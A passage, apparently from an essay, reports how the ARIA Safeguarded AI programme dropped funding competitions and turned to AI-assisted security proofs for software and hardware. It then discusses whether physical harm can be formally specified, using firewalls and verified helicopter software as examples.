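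In November 2025, Dalrymple announced that he had cancelled a competition to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for the programme (ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). The last four or five leading models had all been more capable than he expected, so he thought many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive without his funding. The programme moved the competition's £18 million to its software tools for modelling and proof. He also wanted results sooner, and expected faster feedback from work on information technology.

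Ammann, who has since succeeded him as director, gave another reason in the May 2026 thesis: a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. It has also dropped a planned funding round for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical processes, explaining that rapid progress had disproved its assumption that developers might not release the riskiest AI openly. Projects already under way could finish, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains whose team had interviewed more than 80 people in the industry.

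Ammann's programme is prioritising cybersecurity for now, spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. It plans to turn to cyber-physical systems as the tools mature, although it is due to end in late 2027.

The programme's change of course is weak evidence either way about whether physical harm can be specified. Its stated reasons don't include a failed attempt to do so, and it cancelled the funding round that might have tested this on a larger scale. The choice of cybersecurity does fit a pattern, because security is one of the fields where engineers can state what they want in terms of the system itself. For example, a firewall's specification can list which messages may pass, and engineers can check it without defining harm.

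Success there would show that AI can greatly reduce the effort of producing proofs, which has so far been enormous for large programs. In an earlier American programme, verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on board a manned helicopter. The software's specification described what the computer should do under attack but didn't cover physical injuries, such as damage to a pilot's spine in a hard landing. Ammann lists robots in human environments as a possible later application, and engineers would have to specify injuries for those as well.
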